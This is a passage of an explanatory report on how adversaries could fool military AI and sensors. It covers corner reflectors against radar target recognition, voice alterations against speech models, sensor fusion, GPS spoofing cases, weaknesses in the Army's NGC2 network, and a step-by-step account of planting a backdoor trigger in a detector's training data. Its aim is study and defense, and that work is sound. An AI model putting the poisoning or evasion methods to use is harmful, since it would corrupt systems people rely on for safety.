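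The brightness of each pixel in a radar image shows how much energy came back. Smooth ground reflects the pulse away from the radar and looks dark, while metal vehicles, with their many right angles, look bright. Ordinary paint is far thinner than a 3-centimeter wave, which passes through it and bounces off the metal underneath. Painting zebra stripes on a truck would therefore barely change its radar image. Radar-absorbing paint does weaken the echo, but Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles.

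### RAND's corner reflectors

A cheap way to change a radar image is to add a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles. A pulse that enters the corner bounces between the plates and returns toward the radar, much as the lens in Russia's decoy drones sends radar waves back. For square plates with edges of length a, the strongest echo corresponds to a radar cross-section of

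σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

An object's radar cross-section is the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. Zhang and colleagues give 500 square meters for a reflector one foot wide, which matches a sphere about 25 meters across. Doubling the reflector's edge length makes the echo 16 times as strong.

They tested such reflectors only in simulation. They used MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of ten types of vehicle, which had already been pasted into larger radar scenes. They trained a detector to find each vehicle and name its type, then computed the reflection from a one-foot reflector and added it to the images.

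Their measure was mean average precision. For each type of vehicle, it ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, takes the share of boxes up to and including that one that are correct. It averages these shares over all vehicles of that type, counting zero for any the detector missed, and then averages the results over the types. If a scene has two tanks and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision for tanks is 83%.

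| Test images | Mean average precision |
| --- | --- |
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the center of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| A reflector at the center of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The random reflectors had no effect, so bright spots alone did not confuse the detector. A reflector had to interfere with the vehicle's own echo. The team also tried every position for three reflectors on a few images and found that putting them all near one vehicle worked best.

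Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide something. Blue can retrain its detector, and it may send a camera for a closer look at a bright spot. But the team tested retraining only with reflectors at the center of a vehicle. Red could move them or use larger ones, which the team did not test.

All the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a model can learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which presents a digital attack that warps radar images, cites evidence that the background influences such models. RAND's detector may have relied partly on the ground around each vehicle. If so, its scores are a less reliable measure of how it would perform on vehicles parked somewhere new.

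### Radar attacks outside the computer

Researchers have since computed better positions for reflectors, but only in simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition. Papers in this field generally call an attack "physical" if the simulated changes would be physically possible.

Lemeire and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the direction from which the radar will look. They chose the positions and directions of the reflectors, Θ, to make this number as large as possible:

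J(Θ) = (1/N) · Σ loss( f( I(aₙ) + K(Θ, aₙ) ), y )

I(aₙ) is the radar image of the vehicle from viewing angle aₙ, and K is the image of the reflectors alone from the same angle. The classifier f receives the sum of the two, and y is the correct label. The loss averages over N viewing angles, much as designers of printed patches average over random views. Adding the two images is reasonable because SAR processing is linear, but the sum does not account for reflectors blocking part of the vehicle's echo.

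With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time. If the errors in different views were independent, three radar passes would all give the wrong answer only 33% of the time (0.691³). Radar satellites now pass over often; the company ICEYE alone was operating 48 in June 2025. The attack also counted as a success if the classifier only chose a wrong label from a list of ten vehicle types, so an analyst told that a T-72 tank is a T-62 would still know that a tank was there.

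Two other projects tested real hardware, but measured its effect on the radar signal, not on an AI model. *SARLink* (2024) placed small, adjustable corner reflectors on the ground and detected the changes they made in images from a satellite up to 693 kilometers away. *Tailor-Made Metasurface Camouflage* (2025) tested a patterned surface built to camouflage an object from radar, measuring its echo in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections.

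An enemy could also transmit false echoes. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes real-world tests in which off-the-shelf hardware made car radars report nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Another system in the survey, MadRadar, works out an unknown radar's settings in real time and can also make an object appear to move. These attacks corrupt the radar's measurements, so they could work even if no AI model analyzed the result.

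Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, combined the two approaches. They computed a patch that weakens part of a SAR image enough to fool a detector, and designed it to suit electronic jamming equipment. They claim "strong potential" for physical use. RAND's researchers had doubted that combining them would be worthwhile. A jammer that can put false information anywhere in a SAR image can fool analysts as well as software, so Red would have little reason to use a pattern that fools only the software. Red would also have to track the radar very accurately.

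### Disguising a voice

Blue's third source was intercepted speech. Software can search thousands of recordings for a particular speaker and transcribe what people say. Red wants to defeat both functions without stopping its own listeners from understanding the message.

Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker-identification model on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. They compared Carlini and Wagner's optimized attack with three crude changes that need no knowledge of any model.

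| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times per second a recording stores the sound level. Reducing it by 10% greatly reduced the model's accuracy, although people could not hear the difference. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Reducing the rate to 14,400 removes the frequencies above 7,200 hertz, which listeners hardly need. Blue could counter this by training its model on recordings with many sampling rates.

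The optimized attack did worse than two of the crude methods because Carlini and Wagner had designed it for a different task. It adds static, computed from the gradient of a transcription model, to make the model write a phrase the attacker chose. In RAND's example, the model transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". A transcription model learns to disregard who is speaking, and a speaker-identification model learns to disregard what is said, so a change that strongly affects one may barely affect the other. The optimized static was also too faint to hear.

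Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that even an attacker with full knowledge would do better with ordinary static. Their experiment does not show this, because the attack they tested on speaker identification was designed against a transcription model. It succeeded every time on transcription in their digital tests. A fair comparison would have used static computed against the speaker-identification model, at the same loudness as the ordinary static.

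Crude changes can also defeat transcription. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, suspected that speech models rely on faint parts of the sound that people do not need. They split each recording into its component frequencies, removed the weakest and put the rest back together. If the model still transcribed the word correctly, they removed more, and if it did not, they put some back. The attack needed at most 15 queries per word and no knowledge of the model.

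The method eventually made each of five transcription models fail on at least 85% of words, at distortion levels where the researchers considered the speech still comprehensible to people. In a separate test, they found no significant difference in how well 61 listeners understood altered and unaltered speech. Plain white noise did not fool transcription models without spoiling the recording. Blue's software may therefore still be able to transcribe speech through static that hides who is speaking.

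### From a sound file to the air

In most speech research, "over the air" means that a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it. In military interception, the term also covers radio transmission, which adds noise and may remove part of the signal.

RAND tried the second kind with a small radio transmitter. The received audio had too much static for the transcription software to work, even on the unaltered recordings. The trial therefore shows little about whether the attack would work over a better radio link.

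Attacks played through loudspeakers have succeeded more often. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needs only the model's answers to queries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. They caution that many such tests place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack on speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on digital files but 50% when played aloud.

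The test by Abdullah and colleagues was closer to interception. They sent altered speech over a commercial cellular network to a phone, and it still fooled the models after the compression and data loss of a real call. Red could make the same changes before transmitting and would not need to know which software Blue uses. A noisy military radio might remove the same faint sounds, making Blue's software unreliable even without an attack.

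### Counting the sensors' votes

Sensor fusion combines several sensors' reports into one judgment, most simply by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues expected it to defeat most attacks, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar and a disguised voice doesn't affect a camera.

Suppose the camera, the radar and the radio intercept each detect Red's object 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A patch cuts the camera's detection rate to 10%. Red can also stop transmitting, which leaves nothing to intercept. The table compares a majority vote with a rule that reports the object if any one sensor detects it.

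| What Red does | Detected by majority vote | Detected by any one sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97% | 99.9% |
| Uses a patch | 83% | 99% |
| Keeps radio silence | 81% | 99% |
| Uses a patch and keeps radio silence | 9% | 91% |

Fusion works well against the patch alone. When the patch is combined with radio silence, the majority vote fails almost completely, because the camera and radar must then both report the object. The any-sensor rule still works but produces more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports an object at 5% of empty sites, a search of 1,000 empty sites produces about 7 false alarms under the majority vote and 143 under the any-sensor rule. Blue can do better by treating silence as missing information instead of a vote against the object.

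The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because an unusual object may confuse several models at once, even if nobody designed it to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed.

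The official account, by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is more complicated. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labeled her a vehicle. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and its label then changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The system never labeled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A majority vote on whether she was a pedestrian would therefore have failed, but a vote on whether something was there would have succeeded, since radar and lidar had both detected her more than five seconds before the crash.

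The two accounts also differ on fusion. Zhang and colleagues inferred from the sequence of labels that the car relied on individual sensors instead of fusing their data. The NTSB states that the car fused data from all three, giving priority to certain sensors and more recent detections. If so, the crash is evidence that a car with working fusion can still fail because of how it uses the fused data.

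### What tracking adds

Each time the label changed, Uber's software discarded the record of where the woman had been. If an object is 10 meters from the car's lane and, a second later, 8.6 meters away, it is approaching at 1.4 meters per second and will reach the lane in about six seconds. If the software relabels the object and discards the first position, it can't calculate that speed. Uber's car often treated the woman as stationary for this reason, and it detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

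Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep a running list of objects and match each new detection to the list by position, whatever its label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In a military system with this design, a patch that changed a vehicle's label from "tank" to "truck" for a few frames would not erase the vehicle's path. This method would help less against the attack by Jia and colleagues described earlier, which shifts the box to mislead the tracker about the object's motion.

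### Fooling two sensors at once

Research on self-driving cars had already begun to produce attacks on several types of sensor at once when Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks were limited to one type. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues presented a 3D-printed object in 2021 that fooled camera and lidar together and evaded every fusion-based detector they tested. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and where it reflects the lidar's laser light, so an attacker can optimize one shape to fool both sensors. In 2024, Li and colleagues extended the approach to camera, lidar and radar with a single object.

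An attacker may be able to fool a system that combines two sensors by tampering with only one. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues injected false lidar signals and compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested, including ones that combined lidar with a camera. A single camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If the false lidar points lie in the same direction as a real car, they appear consistent with the camera image even though they are at the wrong distance.

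The newest work mostly relies on simulation:

- *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026) proposes using an infrared laser against the camera and false lidar returns at the same time, so that both sensors report a nonexistent object in the same place. The researchers fed the fusion software the outputs that such equipment would be expected to cause, without building the equipment.
- *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026) presents a patch against detectors that combine visible light and infrared, as many drones could. It can imitate rust, dried mud or urban camouflage. A printed version would have to control the heat the surface gives off as well as its color.
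- *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) reports tests of five fusion algorithms on recorded driving data, with eight simulated attacks on the camera and three on the radar. The tests revealed weaknesses in how the algorithms combine the two.
- *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) describes 3D objects designed with text prompts and the detectors' confidence scores alone, without access to their weights. They fooled both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors, though the paper acknowledges that fusion makes a unified attack harder.

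Fusion therefore makes an attack harder without ruling it out. The physical evidence comes from cars, whose sensors all view an object at the same moment from close by. Blue's camera, radar and radio receivers would observe Red's object from different places and often at different times, so it would be harder for Red to design one object that fools them all. But the time gaps also make accurate reports harder to combine. A truck can drive 30 miles in the hour between a radar pass and a photograph, so Blue could not assume that a disagreement between the two meant an attack.

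## False satellite navigation signals

To combine reports from several sensors, a system must know where each sensor was when it made its observation. Most drones, ships and guided weapons get their position from navigation satellites, such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS). An enemy can therefore mislead a drone by transmitting false satellite signals, without interfering with its camera, radar or any AI model on board.

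### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sends the signal. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by about that much.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a receiver has a cheap clock that may be wrong by much more than a microsecond. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and it needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for them. For satellite number i, the equation is:

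ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured delay multiplied by the speed of light c, r is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, and b is the receiver's clock error.

A one-dimensional example shows which false delays matter. Suppose a receiver stands in the middle of a straight 60-kilometer road, with a transmitter at each end instead of satellites. Each signal takes 100 microseconds to arrive. The receiver computes its position from the difference between the two delays and its clock error from their sum.

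| Change to the signals | Error in the computed position | Clock error computed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both arrive 1 microsecond late | None | 1 microsecond |
| Only the western one arrives 1 microsecond late | 150 meters too far east | 0.5 microseconds |
| The western one arrives 1 microsecond late, the eastern one 1 microsecond early | 300 meters too far east | None |

An attacker who delays every satellite signal by the same amount shifts only the receiver's clock. To create a false position, the attacker has to delay the signals by different amounts. A false time can also do damage, because power grids, communications networks and financial exchanges use GPS to keep time.

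Civil GPS signals can be forged because they are unencrypted and carry nothing to prove their origin, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. The real signals are also weak after traveling about 20,000 kilometers, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. If the transmitter imitates the satellite signals, the receiver may follow the false ones instead. An expert interviewed by the trade magazine Inside GNSS said that many receivers accept anything resembling a GPS signal and compute a position without checking for inconsistencies.

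### Spoofing and jamming

A spoofer imitates satellite signals, so the receiver continues to report a position that looks normal but is wrong. A jammer drowns out the signals with noise. The receiver then usually loses its position, and the crew or the autopilot can switch to another method of navigation.

*GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, because of GPS interference, then landed on time from a different direction. A false position that nobody noticed could have been far more dangerous.

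Public statistics often combine jamming and spoofing. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 ships affected by malicious interference in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. That figure does not show how many of the ships received a false position.

### The 2012 drone test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys took control of a civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long that weighed about 10 pounds and is unrelated to the Hornet used in Ukraine. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) is the team's account of the test.

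The drone hovered at about 60 feet, using GPS to hold its position, while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop 620 meters away. The false signals made the drone's computed position drift, so its autopilot flew the opposite way to compensate. If the computed position moves 10 meters east, for example, an autopilot set to hover will fly the drone 10 meters west.

Besides GPS, the drone had an altimeter, a magnetic sensor and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Their readings were combined by a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts a vehicle's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter used the altimeter instead of the GPS position for height, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS. When false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, the autopilot forced it down. The team caused this descent in its last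 three demonstrations.

Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control of the drone. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting away, and the team had to know its true position to within meters at every moment. They concluded that a spoofer could easily make a drone crash but would struggle to steer one precisely.

The team flew the drone in its "stock" configuration. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) calls the drone "unprotected" and the test conditions ideal. The test is therefore good evidence about drones that depend on civil GPS, but weak evidence about military aircraft with encrypted receivers.

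### Iran's captured RQ-170

The Texas test followed a much bolder claim about a drone that Iran captured in December 2011. The drone was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth aircraft that the CIA used for surveillance. Iran showed it on television, largely intact, but how it came down is disputed.

The claim of spoofing comes mainly from one unnamed Iranian engineer, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's radio links, which forced it onto autopilot, and then gave it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He also said that banners hid the landing gear on television because the drone had damaged its underside in landing, as the altitudes of the landing site and the base differed by a few meters.

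Some evidence makes the story more believable. An Iranian general had said in September that Iran could divert GPS-guided missiles by deception. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the newspaper that redirecting a drone this way was "certainly possible". Iran also argued that a drone with a mechanical failure would have suffered more damage.

A follow-up article, The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, collected the objections:

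- Iran would first have had to find a small stealth aircraft flying at perhaps 40,000 feet. Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, thought its air defenses could not do this. An aviation website replied that a jamming system Iran had recently received from Russia might have picked up the drone's radio signals.
- The drone used encrypted military GPS, which is much harder to forge than the civil signal. James Lewis of CSIS thought Iran might have found a way around the encryption, but only with Russian or Chinese help.
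- Most of the experts considered a malfunction followed by a glide to a rough landing more likely. The hidden landing gear fits this explanation as well as it fits the engineer's.

US officials also blamed a malfunction, and one called the Iranian account "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says*. Iran had a reason to boast that it could hijack US drones, and US officials had a reason to deny it.

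There are two other theories. Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable" but noted that some experts conjectured the drone might have switched to civil GPS when Iran jammed the military signal. In that case, Iran would not have had to break encryption. Another Fox News article attributes a simpler explanation to Humphreys, in which jamming alone confused the drone until it went into landing mode. The article also says the drone had only a civilian receiver, which conflicts with the other accounts.

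The 2012 test showed that spoofing can bring down a drone, but it was done from 620 meters away, with the drone in a known place and a civil receiver on board, so it doesn't settle what happened in this case. None of these accounts cites flight data or a recording of the signals, which would be much better evidence than the damage to the landing gear. Based on the public evidence, spoofing is possible but unproven, and probably less likely than a malfunction. Repetition has nevertheless made the claim seem more certain. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025), a technical paper, states it as fact in a footnote and cites a website's list of top spoofing events.

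### Spoofing in war zones in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for spoofing at sea is much better, because ships broadcast the positions their GPS receivers compute. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analyzed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for impossible movements, such as a ship crossing land, traveling faster than 60 knots, or appearing more than 5 kilometers from where its earlier motion would have taken it. They then identified places where this happened to many ships at once, since a broken transmitter or a captain hiding a cargo would normally affect only one ship.

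They found 31 such zones and judged the evidence of spoofing strong in 22. For 13 of the 22, they also had outside support, such as incident reports or earlier documented spoofing in the region. As a check, they ran the same analysis on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged at most 1% of the vessels at any port.

The Black Sea had the most persistent spoofing, which affected between 902 and 2,297 vessels, depending on how strictly the researchers counted. Many ships, including a cruise ship off Sochi, appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Dozens of ships near Gaza suddenly appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. A crew would immediately recognize such a position as false, so Raymaker and colleagues suspect the signals were meant for drones or missiles and affected the ships by accident.

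Ships in the Red Sea appeared to jump onto long straight lines near Port Sudan. One line had the same latitude, to five decimal places (about a meter), as the false track of the *MSC Antonia*, a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. The line was already in data from January, months before the accident.

Some of the nine strong cases without outside support are less convincing. In the Gulf of Mexico, almost 200 vessels appeared to jump thousands of kilometers on 31 December, and a zone near the Canary Islands also peaked that day. The researchers reproduced the Gulf event with public US data and consider spoofing the best explanation. But a year-end software fault might also affect many ships at once, and they do not include one in their list of alternative explanations.

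The study probably undercounts spoofing, because it excludes shifts of less than 5 kilometers and episodes shorter than half an hour. It also can't identify who sent the signals, since the data contain only the positions the ships computed.

Interference became much more intense around the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 Iran war. On 11 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels and other maritime assets. The count includes jamming and spoofing. On 10 March, Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that ships near the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines toward the strait.

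In May, *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipping association BIMCO, still warned of jamming and spoofing in the strait. It also described attackers who broadcast the positions of nonexistent ships near a vessel's course to make it turn. These broadcasts imitate those of real ships and don't interfere with GPS, so a crew may have its own correct position and still see false traffic. Both organizations advised crews to rely more on radar and on what they could see.

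### A false measurement and a model's error

With the Jeep, the camera recorded the printed patches accurately, but the detector sometimes misinterpreted the picture. At White Sands, the error came earlier, in the signals the drone received. The GPS receiver measured the delays of the false signals and computed the position they implied. The drone appeared to be climbing, so the autopilot made it descend, which would have been the right response to a real climb.

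A false measurement can cause a serious mistake even if every model in the system works perfectly. Suppose a drone's detector correctly identifies a tank 500 meters north of the drone, but spoofing has shifted the drone's computed position 300 meters east. The system will then report the tank 300 meters east of its true location, possibly where a house stands. Retraining the detector would not prevent this error, which comes from the false position.

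The distinction also matters when engineers investigate a failure. They can feed the correct measurement into the system and see whether the error disappears. If it does, they have to protect the sensor or check its data. If the error remains, the fault is in the model or in how the system uses its output.

*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* proposes using neural networks to recognize false satellite signals. An attacker who designed a false signal to evade such a network would be both falsifying a measurement and creating an adversarial example.

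### Defenses and what they leave open

A month after the test, Humphreys told Congress that there was "no quick, easy, and cheap fix" and that even the best defenses were not foolproof (Humphreys, 2012, *Taking It to the House*). He asked the government to add a digital signature to civil GPS so that receivers could verify where a signal came from.

A satellite can put such a signature in the data it sends or in the rapid code that receivers use to measure the signal's delay. The proposals of 2012 allowed up to five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, and a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 9 kilometers in that time. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to send signed data on a civil signal. But a signature on the data proves only that the message is genuine. It doesn't verify when the message arrived, which the receiver uses to compute its position. An attacker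 who records and retransmits real signals can still cause errors, even if the signals are encrypted. Encryption and signatures also don't prevent jamming, and a receiver that switches to an unprotected signal when jammed loses the protection of both.

Inertial sensors receive no outside signal that an enemy could forge. They track a vehicle's movement from a known starting point, but small errors accumulate, so navigation systems regularly correct them with GPS. Humphreys warned in IEEE Spectrum's *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux* that an attack can still work if it shifts the position more slowly than the sensors drift. If cheap sensors may drift by 1 meter per second, the system can't tell a false movement of 0.5 meters per second from ordinary drift. After ten minutes, the position would be off by 300 meters. The GPS corrections can also spread the error. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing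 Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how false GPS data corrupts an aircraft's inertial system, which then no longer provides an independent check.

Antenna methods work because real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones often come from a single transmitter. A receiver with several antennas can compare the directions the signals come from, but the extra equipment adds cost and weight, which matters on a small drone. The paper on antenna orientations proposes a cheaper check that uses signal strengths, which ordinary receivers already measure. An attacker with several transmitters might be harder to detect. Detecting false signals doesn't restore the true position, so the drone still needs another way to navigate.

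A drone can use a camera to find its position without any radio signal. Software compares the ground below with stored maps or satellite pictures. This works poorly in darkness, in cloud, and over water or fresh snow, where there is little to match, and shelling can change the landscape so much that the stored pictures are out of date. It also exposes the drone to visual deception of the kind Russia has tried with painted bombers. If a trained model does the matching, an enemy who can no longer mislead the drone with false satellite signals could try placing adversarial examples on the ground instead.

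## Break-ins and poisoned training data

An enemy who gets inside the other side's network, by hacking it or recruiting an insider, has more ways to make an AI system fail than one who can only act on its sensors from outside with paint, corner reflectors or false satellite signals. The intruder can alter pictures on their way from the camera to the detector. He can also copy the model and design white-box attacks on it, although in RAND's test, attacks made with full knowledge of the model lowered its accuracy by only 10 points more than attacks made with none. If he has permission to change files, he can alter the model's weights or the data used to train the next version.

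Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. RAND's idea of swapping in a reserve model after a theft works only if the owner finds out.

### Loud damage and quiet errors

In their imagined conflict, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy would attack from outside the network, partly because an intruder who can alter pixels can also launch more destructive attacks, such as wiping the servers. Even an intruder who only wants to hide a tank hardly needs an adversarial example, because ordinary editing software can paint the tank out of the picture, which deceives the analyst as well as the detector. This is a good reason to doubt that intruders would use the pixel-level attacks in academic papers, but a weaker reason to ignore tampering in general, because destruction is easy to notice.

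Zhang and colleagues write that an intruder could "subtly manipulate data" while keeping a foothold in the network. If the servers go down, their owners notice immediately, switch to a backup and start looking for the intruder, but they may mistake a wrong answer for an ordinary error.

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 pictures a day, and an intruder alters the five that show a certain missile launcher so that the detector misses it. Staff check 50 pictures a day, chosen at random. They have about a 2.5% chance each day of checking an altered picture, so finding one takes 40 days on average. They would then see a launcher with no box around it. If the detector normally misses one launcher in ten, they would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

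RAND's timetable for responding to attacks on AI also suggests that errors are dangerous when they are hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues expect a defender to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure, then hours to update the software and weeks to train personnel. They call the time needed to detect the attack "highly variable", since it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. They compare this to the contest over radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side had to recognize quickly that the other had defeated one of its devices. An enemy about to launch an offensive may still prefer to wipe the servers, but one who wants to hide launchers for months has good reason to avoid detection.

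### The Army's memo on NGC2

An intruder's chances of getting that kind of access depend mostly on ordinary computer security. In September 2025, an internal US Army memo described serious weaknesses in the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders.

*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers. The transport layer moves information between users, and the infrastructure layer provides computing and storage. The data layer gives all the applications a common source of information and includes AI services, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use. Sharing data this way should speed up decisions, but it could also let one corrupted record reach many applications.

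The Army gave the arms maker Anduril $100 million to build a prototype. Anduril's partners include Palantir, Microsoft and four smaller companies, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. Lockheed Martin is building a second version, but the memo was about Anduril's.

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report, describes three main weaknesses:

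- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's security clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- The platform ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

Chiulli wrote that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, in a passage quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

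The memo reported weaknesses rather than an attack, and none of the published accounts describes an enemy breaking in or mentions tampering with AI. But the first two weaknesses would have helped someone tamper with it. A single stolen password might have given a thief access to all the data on the platform, and without a log, investigators would have struggled to tell which records the thief had changed.

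Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Palantir's statement is consistent with the memo, because the published vulnerability counts are for other companies' applications.

About a month after the memo, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that many issues had been fixed within days or weeks. Collins (2025) went further than Garciga in the headline *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. Garciga's quoted remarks do not make clear whether the Army had by then limited what each user could open or started logging what users did.

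Army officials have since described stricter controls. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (August 2026), the official leading the modernization says every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before the Army accepts it. These checks address the memo's third complaint. Army Cyber Command also assessed NGC2's defenses alongside its field tests over the past year.

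During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. The incident is evidence that the Army can now monitor at least some activity on the platform.

All of this comes from the Army, and none of it includes results from an independent attempt to break in. GAO examined NGC2's schedule and costs rather than its security. It notes that an Army evaluation of an early 2026 test left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests.

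Meanwhile, the Army has started to field the system more widely. Lawrence (2026) reported in September, in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, that this corps was the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

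A code scan looks for flaws in a program's instructions. A neural network's behavior comes mostly from its weights, so a model can be dangerous even if every line of its code is sound. An attacker who can influence the training data can make the model learn a hidden rule. Against an object detector, the attack could work like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a colorful square, that rarely appears in ordinary pictures.
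2. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures of tanks and changes their labels from "tank" to "truck".
3. The defender, unaware of this, trains a detector on the whole collection.
4. The defender tests the detector on ordinary pictures. If the attack has worked as intended, the detector does well, because none of these pictures contains the trigger.
5. In the field, the enemy displays the trigger on or near a tank, and the detector reports a truck.

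The single-layer classifier from the first section, which reports a tank when its score is positive, can show how training creates the rule. Suppose it has one extra input, which is 1 when the trigger is in the picture and 0 otherwise, and that a picture of a tank without the trigger scores +0.5. The extra input's weight starts at zero, so adding the trigger doesn't change the score.

Each training picture that shows a tank with the trigger but is labeled "no tank" lowers the trigger's weight, say by 0.01. After 100 such pictures, the weight is −1.0, and a tank with the trigger scores −0.5. A tank without the trigger still scores +0.5, because its trigger input is zero. The false labels also lower the weights for the tank's real features, but if most of the tanks in the collection are labeled correctly, the correct labels raise those weights again.

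Clean pictures do not change the trigger's weight, because training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, and the trigger's input is zero in a clean picture. In this simple model, 100 poisoned pictures would therefore work as well among a million clean ones as among a thousand. A deep network has no separate input for the trigger and uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor.

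In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker subtly alters the training pictures but keeps their correct labels, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

### A Dutch test on military vehicles

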